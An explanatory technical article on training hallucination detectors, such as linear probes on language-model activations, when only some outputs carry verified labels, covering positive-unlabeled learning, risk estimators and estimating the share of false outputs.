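# Training truthfulness detectors when only some model outputs carry verified labels

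## What a truthfulness detector is trained on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call an output a hallucination when it is factually wrong or when the source it should be based on does not support it. A truthfulness detector is a classifier that estimates how likely an output is to be a hallucination. Some detectors use only the text. Others use the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can require little enough computation to run while the model is still writing.

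A truthfulness detector learns from model outputs labeled as true or false. Outputs are plentiful because a deployed model produces them constantly, but labels are harder to get because somebody has to look things up. Developers therefore tend to train on a few outputs that a person has checked, a large pool that nobody has checked, and often some automatic labels of doubtful quality. How much a detector can learn from this mixture, and how far anyone should trust it, depends on which outputs are labeled and how they were labeled.

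### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) defines a detector as any function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for answers more likely to be hallucinated.

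A linear probe is about the simplest such function that reads activations. Its designer picks one layer and one token position, takes the activation h found there, and computes

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations: the score depends only on how far h lies along it. Training means choosing w and b to make the cross-entropy loss small, averaged over the training outputs:

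loss = −[y log(score) + (1 − y) log(1 − score)]

where y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 for a true output. The language model itself stays fixed, so a probe on Llama-3.1-8B has only 4,097 numbers to fit. The label enters through y and nowhere else. If y is wrong, the same arithmetic pushes w the wrong way, and nothing in the formula registers the mistake.

A probe can use an activation from before the answer begins or from near the end of the finished answer, and *PEP* covers both settings. Before the answer begins, there is nothing to be true or false, so a probe there can at best estimate whether the model tends to fail on that kind of question. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead score every token, using activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Their targets are fabricated entities,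 such as names, dates and citations, that a web search fails to support. They give each entity the highest score of any token in it, which makes sense for a phrase like "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

### Thresholds, recall, precision and AUROC

To turn a score into a decision, someone sets a threshold and treats every output above it as suspect. Suppose, here and in all later calculations, that a model has produced 10,000 outputs, 2,000 of them false. A second language model, the LLM judge, labels each output true or false. It flags as false 70% of the false outputs and 10% of the true ones.

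| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False outputs | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| True outputs | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of false outputs that the judge flags, 1,400 out of 2,000, or 0.70. The false-positive rate is the share of true outputs that it flags anyway, 800 out of 8,000, or 0.10. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 1,400 out of 2,200, or 0.64. (Accuracy is 0.86, which sounds better than it is. A judge that never flagged anything would score 0.80.)

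Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one class only, so they can stay the same while the mix of true and false outputs changes, but precision changes with the mix. When the same judge checks a better model, one with 500 false outputs in 10,000, it catches 350 of them and raises 950 false alarms. Precision drops to 0.27, although the judge is as good as before.

Raising the threshold reduces both the number of false alarms and the number of false outputs caught. AUROC summarizes this trade-off as the probability that a random false output scores higher than a random true one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The judge above gives only two scores, so many pairs tie. It ranks 63% of pairs correctly and ties on 34%, for an AUROC of 0.80.

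A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many fabrications. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87 but caught only 65% of the fabricated entities at a false-positive rate of 10%. They also used a stronger version of the probe to stop the model mid-answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. When this reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount, around half of the correct answers were lost too.

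Other studies report much higher figures. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on a single middle layer of three open models and got AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four benchmarks of true and false text. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network rarely raised the AUROC by more than 0.01. The choice of benchmarks probably explains part of these high scores. One of the four, HaluEval, contains wrong answers that a model wrote on request. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned a language model as a detector and reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.996 on HaluEval. The same method scored only 0.66 and 0.67 on two benchmarks of hallucinations that arose naturally. The comparison is loose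 because the probes and the fine-tuned detector are different tools, but it is reason enough to check where a benchmark's examples came from before relying on a detector's score.

### Where the labels come from

Human fact-checking is the standard that other labels are judged against, and it is slow. Chen and colleagues had people check answers against retrieved documents, some of them 94,000 characters long. An answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence contradicted the document or made a claim absent from it. They trained 18 annotators over two rounds and collected up to six votes per sentence, partly because a single annotator still got roughly one label in four wrong.

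Developers can collect user complaints at almost no cost, but only from people who noticed a problem and reported it. *Feedback by Design* (2026) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed towards crude acceptance or rejection. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants could not tell whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and such people are unlikely to report one. OpenAI tests new models on conversations that users flagged for factual errors, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and that their error rates do not carry over to ordinary use.

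User complaints can still be useful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using feedback from chat logs to improve models helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models fixed the problem a user had pointed out far more reliably when they could see the feedback, and that LLM judges often preferred the unfixed version. A complaint can therefore identify a problem that an LLM judge misses. It still needs to be checked before it counts as a confirmed hallucination, since people also complain about tone, length and refusals. The lack of a complaint is very weak evidence that an output is true.

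Labeling outputs by their similarity to a reference answer takes little effort once a dataset of questions and answers exists, but it can't be done without one. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share. An output that scores below a cut-off is labeled "hallucinated", but the cut-off varies between studies. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work with cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 would be labeled truthful under the first and hallucinated under the second.

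The cut-off also determines whether ROUGE misses more hallucinations or falsely reports more. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which counts refusals as hallucinations along with wrong answers, compared ROUGE at a cut-off of 0.3 with human verdicts and found a recall of 0.957 but a precision of only 0.40. The 200 answers in that comparison over-represented cases where ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed, so precision on ordinary answers may well be higher. Valjakka and colleagues tuned the cut-off to agree with their human labels, which gave values between 0.03 and 0.10. At those values, ROUGE-L missed more hallucinations than it falsely reported.

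Underneath the cut-offs lies a disagreement about what the label means. Valjakka and colleagues separate two criteria:

- Reference faithfulness: an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
- Factual correctness: an answer is hallucinated only if some claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific claim that is untrue.

Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the reference answer is "George Eliot". If the model replies "George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans", it has added a true detail that the reference lacks. The reply is factually correct, but it counts as a hallucination under strict faithfulness to the reference. Training on faithfulness labels would therefore push a detector to treat extra detail as a sign of falsehood. Faithfulness is a sensible target when the model is supposed to stick to a supplied document, but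 a poor one for general questions with two-word reference answers.

LLM judges can assess an answer's meaning, not just its word overlap with a reference, and they cost far less than human annotators. Many pipelines combine word matching with an LLM judge. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), for instance, labels an answer to a trivia question truthful if it contains an accepted answer word for word, and sends only the unmatched answers to a judge. Long answers cost more to judge. Obeso and colleagues had a leading model use web search to verify each entity separately, a procedure they call expensive. Judges also make mistakes, at rates that vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. If the prompt is vague, a judge can end up assessing faithfulness when its operator wanted correctness.

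### Three data situations

Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, write each example as a triple (x, y, s), a notation that suits detectors well. The features x are the detector's inputs, usually activations. The true status y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, whether or not anyone knows it. The flag s is 1 if a trusted check has verified the output and 0 if not. Training sets differ in which combinations of y and s they contain.

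Complaint queues and incident logs typically yield confirmed hallucinations plus an unchecked pool. Every output with s = 1 has y = 1, because nobody opens a ticket to report that an answer was right. An output with s = 0 could be either. Learning from data of this shape is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, with "positive" here meaning hallucinated. Suppose that trusted checks have confirmed 500 of the 2,000 false outputs in the stream above. Three quantities then describe the situation:

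- The class prior π = Pr(y = 1), the share of all outputs that are hallucinated: 2,000 out of 10,000, or 0.20.
- The label frequency c = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1), the share of hallucinations that end up confirmed: 500 out of 2,000, or 0.25.
- The propensity e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x), the chance that a hallucination with features x ends up confirmed. Its average over all hallucinations is c.

The developer can observe only the product πc, the share of outputs confirmed false, which is 500 out of 10,000, or 0.05. Checks would also have confirmed 500 if 5,000 outputs were false and a tenth of them had been caught. The developer can't treat every unconfirmed output as true, because the probe would then be trained on 1,500 hallucinations labelled as true. PU methods use risk estimators, which are formulas for the training loss that correct for these hidden hallucinations, and most of them need π as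 an input.

Bekker and Davis distinguish a single training set, where the unlabelled examples are those left after the labelled ones are removed, from the case-control set-up, where the unlabelled examples are a sample of everything. A formula written for one gives wrong answers on the other. The running example follows the case-control pattern because its unlabelled sample is the whole stream of 10,000 outputs with the labels hidden, including the 500 that are also in the confirmed set. Hallucinations therefore make up 20% of it. If the developer had removed those 500, the remaining 9,500 would contain 1,500 hallucinations, or 15.8%. Software written for two independent samples would count 2,500 hallucinations in all and put c at 0.20 instead of 0.25.

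An auditor who draws outputs and checks them gets better data, because the checked subset records both outcomes: s = 1 occurs with y = 1 and with y = 0. If the 500 confirmed hallucinations came from checking 2,500 outputs at random, about 2,000 others would be verified as true. With both kinds of label, ordinary supervised training works, and the share of failures among the checked outputs estimates π directly. If the auditor records only the failures, the data reduce to the PU form, and a PU method must rely on assumptions to recover the information the auditor discarded.

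Many real audits fall into this category. Valjakka and colleagues have human verdicts of both kinds on 900 answers, and Chen and colleagues on 3,224. PU learning is the wrong model for such data, or at least wasteful. However, the checked outputs may not resemble the rest. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, to find more hallucinations per hour of annotation. The 35% hallucination rate in their data is partly due to that filter, so it would be a bad estimate of π for live traffic.

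In the remaining case, no output has a trusted check, so s = 0 throughout, but each comes with a guess at y, and some of these guesses are wrong. When the judge labels all 10,000 outputs, it marks 22% of them false, which is close to the true 20% mostly by luck. It marks 600 hallucinations true and 800 true outputs false. These errors nearly cancel in the total but not in the loss, where each of the 1,400 mislabeled outputs pulls w in the wrong direction. Developers can also create this situation by guessing labels for an unchecked pool, as the detection method HaloScope does.

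Most developers will have judge labels for every output, human checks for a few thousand, and a queue of complaints. In that case, the outputs verified as true are worth finding before trying a positive-unlabeled (PU) method, even if they are only recorded in a fact-checker's spreadsheet.

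## Learning from confirmed hallucinations and unchecked outputs

Sometimes nobody has verified any outputs as true, and the developer has only 500 confirmed hallucinations and a stream of unchecked outputs. Training a probe requires examples of both classes, so the obvious shortcut is to assume that every unchecked output is true, label it that way, and train as usual. Bekker and Davis call this the simplest and most naive assumption.

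The shortcut mislabels 75% of the hallucinations the detector is supposed to find (1,500 of 2,000) but none of the true outputs. More data of the same kind won't help, because every error labels a hallucination as true, so the errors don't average out.

### What the shortcut teaches a probe

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) shows that a probe trained this way still learns something useful. In the paper's setup, there is a single training set, so the 500 confirmed outputs form one class and the remaining 9,500 form the other. The probe then estimates P(s = 1 | x), the probability that a checker has confirmed an output with features x as false. The developer wants P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the output is false, whether or not anyone has checked it.

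To link the two, Elkan and Noto assume that every hallucination has the same chance of confirmation, whatever its features. This is the "selected completely at random" assumption, or SCAR, and it makes the propensity e(x) equal to the label frequency c everywhere. The link then takes three lines:

P(s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 and y = 1 | x), because checkers confirm only hallucinations

= P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) · P(y = 1 | x), by the product rule

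= c · P(y = 1 | x), by SCAR

So every score is the right probability multiplied by c. In the running example c is 0.25, so an output with an 80% chance of being false scores 0.20 and one with a 40% chance scores 0.10. The scores still rank the outputs correctly, so the AUROC doesn't change. But no output can score above 0.25, so at the usual threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.5c, here 0.125, or dividing every score by c fixes this.

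A fact-checker who wants the 100 most suspect outputs needs only a ranking, which the shortcut provides under SCAR. Someone who wants to block answers above a given probability of falsehood also needs c.

Elkan and Noto estimate c, the fraction of positives that are labeled, as the average score on held-out confirmed examples. In a test on 1,500 synthetic points, they got 0.193 from 20 held-out examples, close to the true value of 0.2. The estimate assumes that a confirmed example's features are enough to determine that it is positive. When true and false outputs have overlapping features, this assumption fails and the average is too low.

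They also offer a second way to use c, which is to enter each unconfirmed output in the training set twice, once as false and once as true, with weights that add up to 1. The weight on the "false" copy is the probability that the output is a hallucination given that nobody has confirmed it:

weight = (1 − c)/c · P(s = 1 | x) / (1 − P(s = 1 | x))

An output that scores 0.125 has an even chance of being false before considering whether it was confirmed. Its "false" copy gets a weight of 3 × 0.125/0.875, or 0.43, which is a little under a half because the lack of a confirmation is slight evidence of truth. Elkan and Noto tested both methods on a search for entries missing from a protein database. They used 2,453 known members and 4,906 unlabeled records, 348 of which belonged in the database. Both methods beat the best earlier method.

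All this assumes that the trained classifier approximates P(s = 1 | x). A linear probe is a logistic regression, which usually gives decent probabilities, but more flexible methods may not. In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) hid 75% of the positive labels in 14 tabular datasets, choosing them at random so that SCAR held. They then trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. Its average AUROC was 0.90 with all the labels, but only 0.59 when the unlabeled examples were treated as negative. XGBoost versions of the two PU risks described below reached 0.77 and 0.81.

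That seems to contradict Elkan and Noto, since the ranking should have been preserved. The trees were probably flexible enough to learn which positives happened to have labels. A classifier that memorizes s on its training set isn't estimating P(s = 1 | x), so the guarantee about ranking doesn't apply to it.

### Subtracting the hidden hallucinations

Another approach leaves the individual labels alone and corrects the totals. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the confirmed hallucinations and 24% of the whole stream. Only 400 of its 2,400 flags are on confirmed hallucinations, so its precision appears very poor, at 17%.

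Under SCAR, the confirmed hallucinations are a fair sample of all hallucinations, so the detector should catch about 80% of all hallucinations too. With π = 0.20, 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs are hallucinations, and the detector catches about 1,600 of them. The other 800 of its 2,400 flags must be on true outputs. The false-positive rate is therefore 800 out of 8,000, or 10%, and the precision is 1,600 out of 2,400, or 67%. These estimates require no verified true outputs, but they depend on an accurate value of π.

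The same subtraction works on a training loss. Write g for the probe's raw score w·h + b, loss(g, +1) for the loss when the label is "false", and loss(g, −1) for the loss when the label is "true". Let E_P, E_N and E_U be averages over the hallucinations, the true outputs and the stream. With full labels, the quantity to minimize would be

risk = π·E_P[loss(g, +1)] + (1 − π)·E_N[loss(g, −1)]

The developer can't compute E_N without verified true outputs. But the stream is a mixture of the two classes, so

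E_U[loss(g, −1)] = π·E_P[loss(g, −1)] + (1 − π)·E_N[loss(g, −1)]

Solving this for the part with E_N and substituting gives

risk = π·E_P[loss(g, +1)] + E_U[loss(g, −1)] − π·E_P[loss(g, −1)]

This is the unbiased PU risk, which du Plessis and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s. The middle term treats the whole stream as true, as the shortcut does, and the last term subtracts the loss that the hidden hallucinations added. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the detector above has a risk of 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.24 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.12. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 400 missed hallucinations and 800 false alarms make 1,200 errors in 10,000 outputs.

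*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) points out that minimizing this risk gives the same classifier as training with full labels would, given a loss such as cross-entropy, a flexible enough model and unlimited data. The classifier's scores estimate P(y = 1 | x) directly, so 0.5 is again a sensible threshold.

For a linear probe with cross-entropy loss, the formula becomes surprisingly simple. The difference loss(g, +1) − loss(g, −1) is just −g, so

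risk = E_U[ln(1 + e^g)] − π·E_P[g]

Since g is linear in h, the confirmed set affects the result only through its average activation. The risk is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero shows that the average score over the stream is exactly π at the minimum. If a developer supplies the wrong π, the detector's average score will therefore match that wrong value, and the developer can't detect the error from the training loss.

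### When the risk goes below zero

The expression E_U[loss(g, −1)] − π·E_P[loss(g, −1)] estimates the average loss on true outputs, multiplied by 1 − π. That quantity can't be negative, but the estimate can be, because it is a difference between averages over two finite samples.

Suppose a probe memorizes the 500 confirmed hallucinations, scoring each of them 0.99 and everything else 0.01. The cross-entropy loss for labeling an output "true" is 4.6 if its score is 0.99 and 0.01 if its score is 0.01. The confirmed outputs make up 5% of the stream, so E_U[loss(g, −1)] is about 0.24. π·E_P[loss(g, −1)] is 0.20 × 4.6, or 0.92, so the difference is −0.68. With scores of 0.9999 and 0.0001, the difference falls to −1.38, and it has no lower bound. The probe therefore does extremely well by this formula even though it misses all 1,500 hidden hallucinations.

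The subtraction went wrong because it relies on hidden hallucinations scoring about the same as confirmed ones. That stops being true of the training data once the probe has memorized the confirmed set, so the formula subtracts large losses that the hidden hallucinations never added to the stream's total.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) showed this happening on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained a small neural network to separate even digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. Under the unbiased risk, the training loss kept falling and went negative. The network at first made fewer errors on new images than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but it ended up making more.

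Their fix is to stop the estimated loss on true outputs at zero:

risk = π·E_P[loss(g, +1)] + max{0, E_U[loss(g, −1)] − π·E_P[loss(g, −1)]}

With this non-negative risk, the same network finished with the lowest test error of the three. Because the estimate can't go below zero, it is slightly too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that for any fixed detector this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. For the detector with the 10% false-positive rate, and assuming independent samples of 500 and 10,000, their inequality gives a chance of less than one in 10^30 that the estimate is negative. A clearly negative value during training is therefore almost certainly a sign of memorization rather than an unlucky sample.

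Whether a linear probe needs the fix is less clear. Kiryo and colleagues also trained a plain linear model on the digits, and the two risks gave identical results. But that model had 784 inputs and nearly 60,000 training images. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 inputs and, in the running example, only 10,000 model outputs to train on, so it has far more room to memorize them.

### Training the probe

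A developer who has a confirmed set, a stream and a value for π can train a probe with the non-negative risk as follows:

1. Run the language model over the 500 confirmed outputs and the 10,000 outputs in the stream, and store each one's activation h from the chosen layer and token position. If the stored stream leaves out the confirmed outputs, put them back.
2. Set some outputs of both kinds aside for comparing settings later.
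3. Shuffle the rest and split it into batches, each with about 20 stream outputs for every confirmed one.
4. For each batch, compute three average losses: A for the confirmed outputs labeled "false", B for the stream outputs labeled "true", and C for the confirmed outputs labeled "true".
5. If B − πC is zero or more, adjust w and b slightly to lower πA + B − πC.
6. If B − πC is negative, adjust w and b to raise B − πC, and ignore A for that batch.
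7. Repeat from step 3 until results on the outputs from step 2 stop improving.

At step 6, the max in the formula would by itself leave only A to minimize, and lowering A pushes the scores of the confirmed outputs up still further. Kiryo and colleagues instead reverse the direction of the update, so that the probe partly unlearns what it has memorized. A batch with only 25 confirmed outputs can give a negative value by chance, so they also allow a small tolerance before step 6 applies and a smaller step size when it does.

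For flexible models, the recommended replacement for cross-entropy is the sigmoid loss, which is 1/(1 + e^g) for the label "false" and 1/(1 + e^(−g)) for "true". It never exceeds 1, so the risk can't go to minus infinity. The losses for the two labels also add up to 1, which reduces the unbiased risk to 2π·E_P[loss(g, +1)] + E_U[loss(g, −1)] − π. Minimizing this is the same as training an ordinary classifier to separate confirmed hallucinations from unchecked outputs, with a weight of 2π on the confirmed ones. However, the sigmoid loss pushes scores toward extremes, so they can be used for a yes-or-no decision but not as probabilities.

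Is this better than paying someone to verify true outputs? Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that helps here. Let n_P, n_U and n_N be the numbers of confirmed hallucinations, stream outputs and verified true outputs. Under mild conditions on the loss and the model, PU learning is likely to beat ordinary training when

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

In the running example, the left side is 0.019 and the inequality holds as long as n_N is below about 1,780, so the unchecked stream is worth roughly that many verified true outputs. This estimate compares upper bounds on error, not the errors themselves, and assumes π is known. A random audit that confirmed 500 hallucinations would also verify about 2,000 true outputs, just enough for the comparison to favor ordinary training.

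### Learning from correct statements alone

PU learning doesn't need verified true outputs, but it does need false ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector typically can't be trained on true statements without false ones, even though true statements are easy to find in reference works.

Karbasi and colleagues imagine a numbered list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is the real one, but the detector isn't told which. It receives true statements one at a time and eventually receives them all. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. The detector must decide whether the model ever produces a falsehood, and it succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues show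 that this is possible only for lists of worlds where a learner could identify the real world from true statements alone. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which lists meet this condition, and few lists do.

A small example shows the difficulty. Number all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model produces every statement. At first the detector sees statement 1 again and again. It has to answer "hallucinates" sooner or later, because statement 1 may be the only true one. Then statement 2 appears, again and again, and the same reasoning leads to the same answer. If this continues forever, every statement was true and the model never hallucinated, yet the detector kept coming back to the wrong verdict. (The paper's own illustration uses worlds in which only the multiples of some number are true. It doesn't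 work as an example of impossibility, because the smallest number that ever appears identifies the world.)

Labeled false statements make detection possible for every countable collection of worlds, meaning any collection whose members can be numbered in a list, even an infinite one. If every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label, the detector only has to check whether the model produces any statement labeled "false". Every model that hallucinates will eventually fail this check, and no other model will. But this requires far more labels than 500 confirmed hallucinations provide. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false statements are enough and what happens if some of the labels are wrong.

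An unchecked stream contains both true and false statements. PU methods take the proportion of falsehoods as given, and the confirmed set shows what those falsehoods look like, so subtraction can recover averages over the true outputs. PU methods also aim only for a low average error on individual outputs, whereas the theorem requires a verdict on the whole model that is eventually perfect.

The PU formulas would work just as well with the classes swapped, using verified true outputs and an unchecked stream, if somebody supplied π. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which is about whether the model hallucinates. Anyone who knows that π is above zero already knows that it does, so the hard part is determining π.

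### How PU algorithms compare

Many PU algorithms now exist, but their published results are hard to compare. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 of them under the same conditions on two image datasets and two smaller tabular ones. No algorithm performed best in every test, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

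One reason for the confusion is that many researchers had chosen settings such as the learning rate and the stopping point using a validation set with verified negatives, which a real PU problem by definition doesn't have. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to choose these settings that need only confirmed and unchecked examples.

The first is proxy accuracy, which is 2π times the share of confirmed hallucinations that the detector flags, plus the share of the stream it does not flag. For the detector above, it is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.76 = 1.08. True accuracy is lower by π, so here it is 0.88. Since this difference is the same for every detector, the proxy ranks detectors correctly if π is correct.

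Proxy AUC is the AUROC computed with all unchecked examples treated as negatives, so it doesn't require π. When a confirmed hallucination is compared with a random output from the stream, the other output is also a hallucination 20% of the time, and in those cases the confirmed one scores higher only half the time. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.87 would get a proxy AUC of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.87, or about 0.80. This is too low, but proxy AUC still ranks the candidate detectors in the right order, at least under SCAR and with enough data.

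Most algorithms performed almost as well when these substitutes replaced true labels in the choice of settings. On one task built from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative method was 82.4% accurate when true labels guided the choice and 82.0% accurate when proxy accuracy did. But the accuracy of an algorithm named Holistic-PU fell from 82% to 50%, which is chance on that task. Another, P3MIX-E, had an AUROC of 0.93 but an accuracy of exactly 50% when proxy AUC guided the choice, apparently because it labeled every image positive. It ranked the images very well but had a useless threshold, so a developer who selects a probe by proxy AUC still has to set the threshold separately.

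Wang and colleagues also found that many comparisons had been unfair to methods based on the unbiased risk. Those methods assume the case-control set-up, but researchers usually tested them on pools with the labeled positives removed. Such a pool contains a smaller share of positives than π, so the formula subtracts too much. Labeling more positives increases this mismatch, so extra labels made these methods worse.

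Putting the labeled positives back into the pool fixes this mismatch, so step 1 of the training recipe includes it. On the same CIFAR-10 task, accuracy rose from 80% to 86% for the unbiased risk and from 82% to 86% for the non-negative one. On a harder CIFAR-10 task, the unbiased risk gained 11 points. But the non-negative method's AUROC stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the mismatch had mostly shifted that method's threshold.

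Balanced image tasks are also easier than most hallucination data. Zavitsanos and Paliouras use datasets in which only 1% to 14% of examples are positive, which may be closer to the outputs of a good language model. Because AUROC can be misleadingly high when positives are rare, they prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. With a quarter of the positives labeled, XGBoost scored 0.22 on this measure with the shortcut, 0.43 with the non-negative risk and 0.65 with full labels.

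Their own method reached 0.52 by combining the PU risk with the focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)³, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This reduces the loss to a thousandth of its usual value for an easy example with p = 0.9, and to about a third for a hard one with p = 0.3. Training therefore focuses on positives that resemble negatives, but the scores are no longer reliable probabilities. A random forest adapted to PU data did equally well.

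In this study, five-layer neural networks trained with the unbiased and non-negative risks had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.54, barely above chance. Zavitsanos and Paliouras don't report results for the same network trained on fully labeled data, so the network or its settings may be at fault rather than the PU risk. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that the non-negative risk will work well with every flexible model.

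Another test of the focal PU risk was detecting misstatements in companies' annual reports, where labels are naturally missing. About 1% of the 47,086 reports contained a misstatement. Auditors often discover misstatements years later, so around 40% of those in the training data had no label yet. Complaints about a chatbot's errors arrive late too. If an auditor reads as many top-ranked reports as there are misstatements, 17.6% of those reports are misstated when a neural network trained with the shortcut ranks them, and 19.1% when the same network is trained with the focal PU risk. The gain is real but much smaller than the benchmark results suggested.

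### The missing evidence on activation probes

All of these experiments used images or tables. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a probe on a language model's activations with the unbiased or the non-negative PU risk, whether to detect hallucinations or anything else.

Several papers come close to training a hallucination detector on activations with the unbiased positive-unlabeled (PU) risk. *HaloScope* (2024) and *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) both describe a model's unlabeled outputs as a mixture with a hallucinated share π, as the PU risk does, but their methods then guess which class each output belongs to instead of subtracting averages. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses the unbiased risk with language models, but to adapt them to individual users. A master's thesis proposal, *Fast, High-Recall Hallucination Flagging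 in Large Language Models*, proposes PU learning for hallucinations, but with signals that take little compute, such as token probabilities, in place of activations, and it has no results yet.

The application closest to oversight is *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), which looks for false alarms among the cases that a safety monitor has flagged. The labeled examples are safe cases that the monitor passed, while the unlabeled safe examples are all cases that it flagged, so the SCAR assumption cannot hold.

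Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on between 1 and 10 positive examples. Using every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) worked better than using equal numbers of each class, raising the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Those negatives all had verified labels. The results of Zavitsanos and Paliouras are a reason for caution about treating unchecked outputs as negatives, even when bad outputs are rare and nearly all the unchecked ones are fine. Positives were rare in their data too, and this practice still did a lot of damage.

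The derivations hold for any x, so the formulas apply unchanged to activations. It is not yet known how quickly a probe with 4,096 inputs memorizes a few hundred confirmed hallucinations, or how much the non-negative risk then helps. This would be easy to test. Someone could take the human verdicts that Chen and colleagues collected, hide three quarters of the hallucination labels, train one probe with the shortcut and one with each PU risk, and compare them with a probe trained on all the labels.

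## Estimating how many unchecked outputs are false

Most PU methods need a value for π, and so far the running example has simply supplied one. For the detector that flags 80% of the confirmed hallucinations and 24% of the stream, the same subtraction as before works under SCAR with any assumed π:

precision = 0.80π / 0.24

false-positive rate = (0.24 − 0.80π) / (1 − π)

| Assumed π | Precision | False-positive rate |
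|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.20 (the true value) | 67% | 10% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 117% | −6% |

The detector is the same in every row. A developer who assumed a π of 0.30 would report that it never raises a false alarm, even though a third of its flags are wrong. The last row is impossible, so π can't be above 0.30. Confirmed and unchecked outputs can rule out high values of π in this way, but they provide very little information about low ones.

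### Why the data leave π open

The stream contains 500 confirmed hallucinations, so π is at least 0.05. The data alone don't determine where π lies between 0.05 and the upper limit. Suppose that only 1,000 outputs in the stream are false, and that another 1,000 are true but have activations just like those of hallucinations. An algorithm given only activations couldn't distinguish this stream from one with 2,000 hallucinations, though a fact-checker could.

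Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general version. If P is the distribution of hallucinations and N that of true outputs, then

stream = πP + (1 − π)N = (π − γ)P + (1 − π + γ)N′

Here N′ is N with some of P mixed in, and γ can be anything from 0 to π. In the example above, γ is 0.10 and a ninth of N′ comes from P.

In *Nonparametric semi-supervised learning of class proportions*, Jain, White and colleagues (2016) prove that every π up to some maximum fits the data equally well and that no higher value fits. Each kind of output has a ratio of its frequency in the stream to its frequency among the confirmed hallucinations, and the maximum is the lowest of these ratios.

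This maximum equals π if some region of activation space contains hallucinations and no true outputs. Everything the stream has in that region is a hallucination, so the ratio there is exactly π. The region doesn't have to contain most of the hallucinations. (A weaker condition, irreducibility, also pins π down. It requires only that N is not itself a mixture with some of P in it, but under this condition alone, estimates can converge arbitrarily slowly.)

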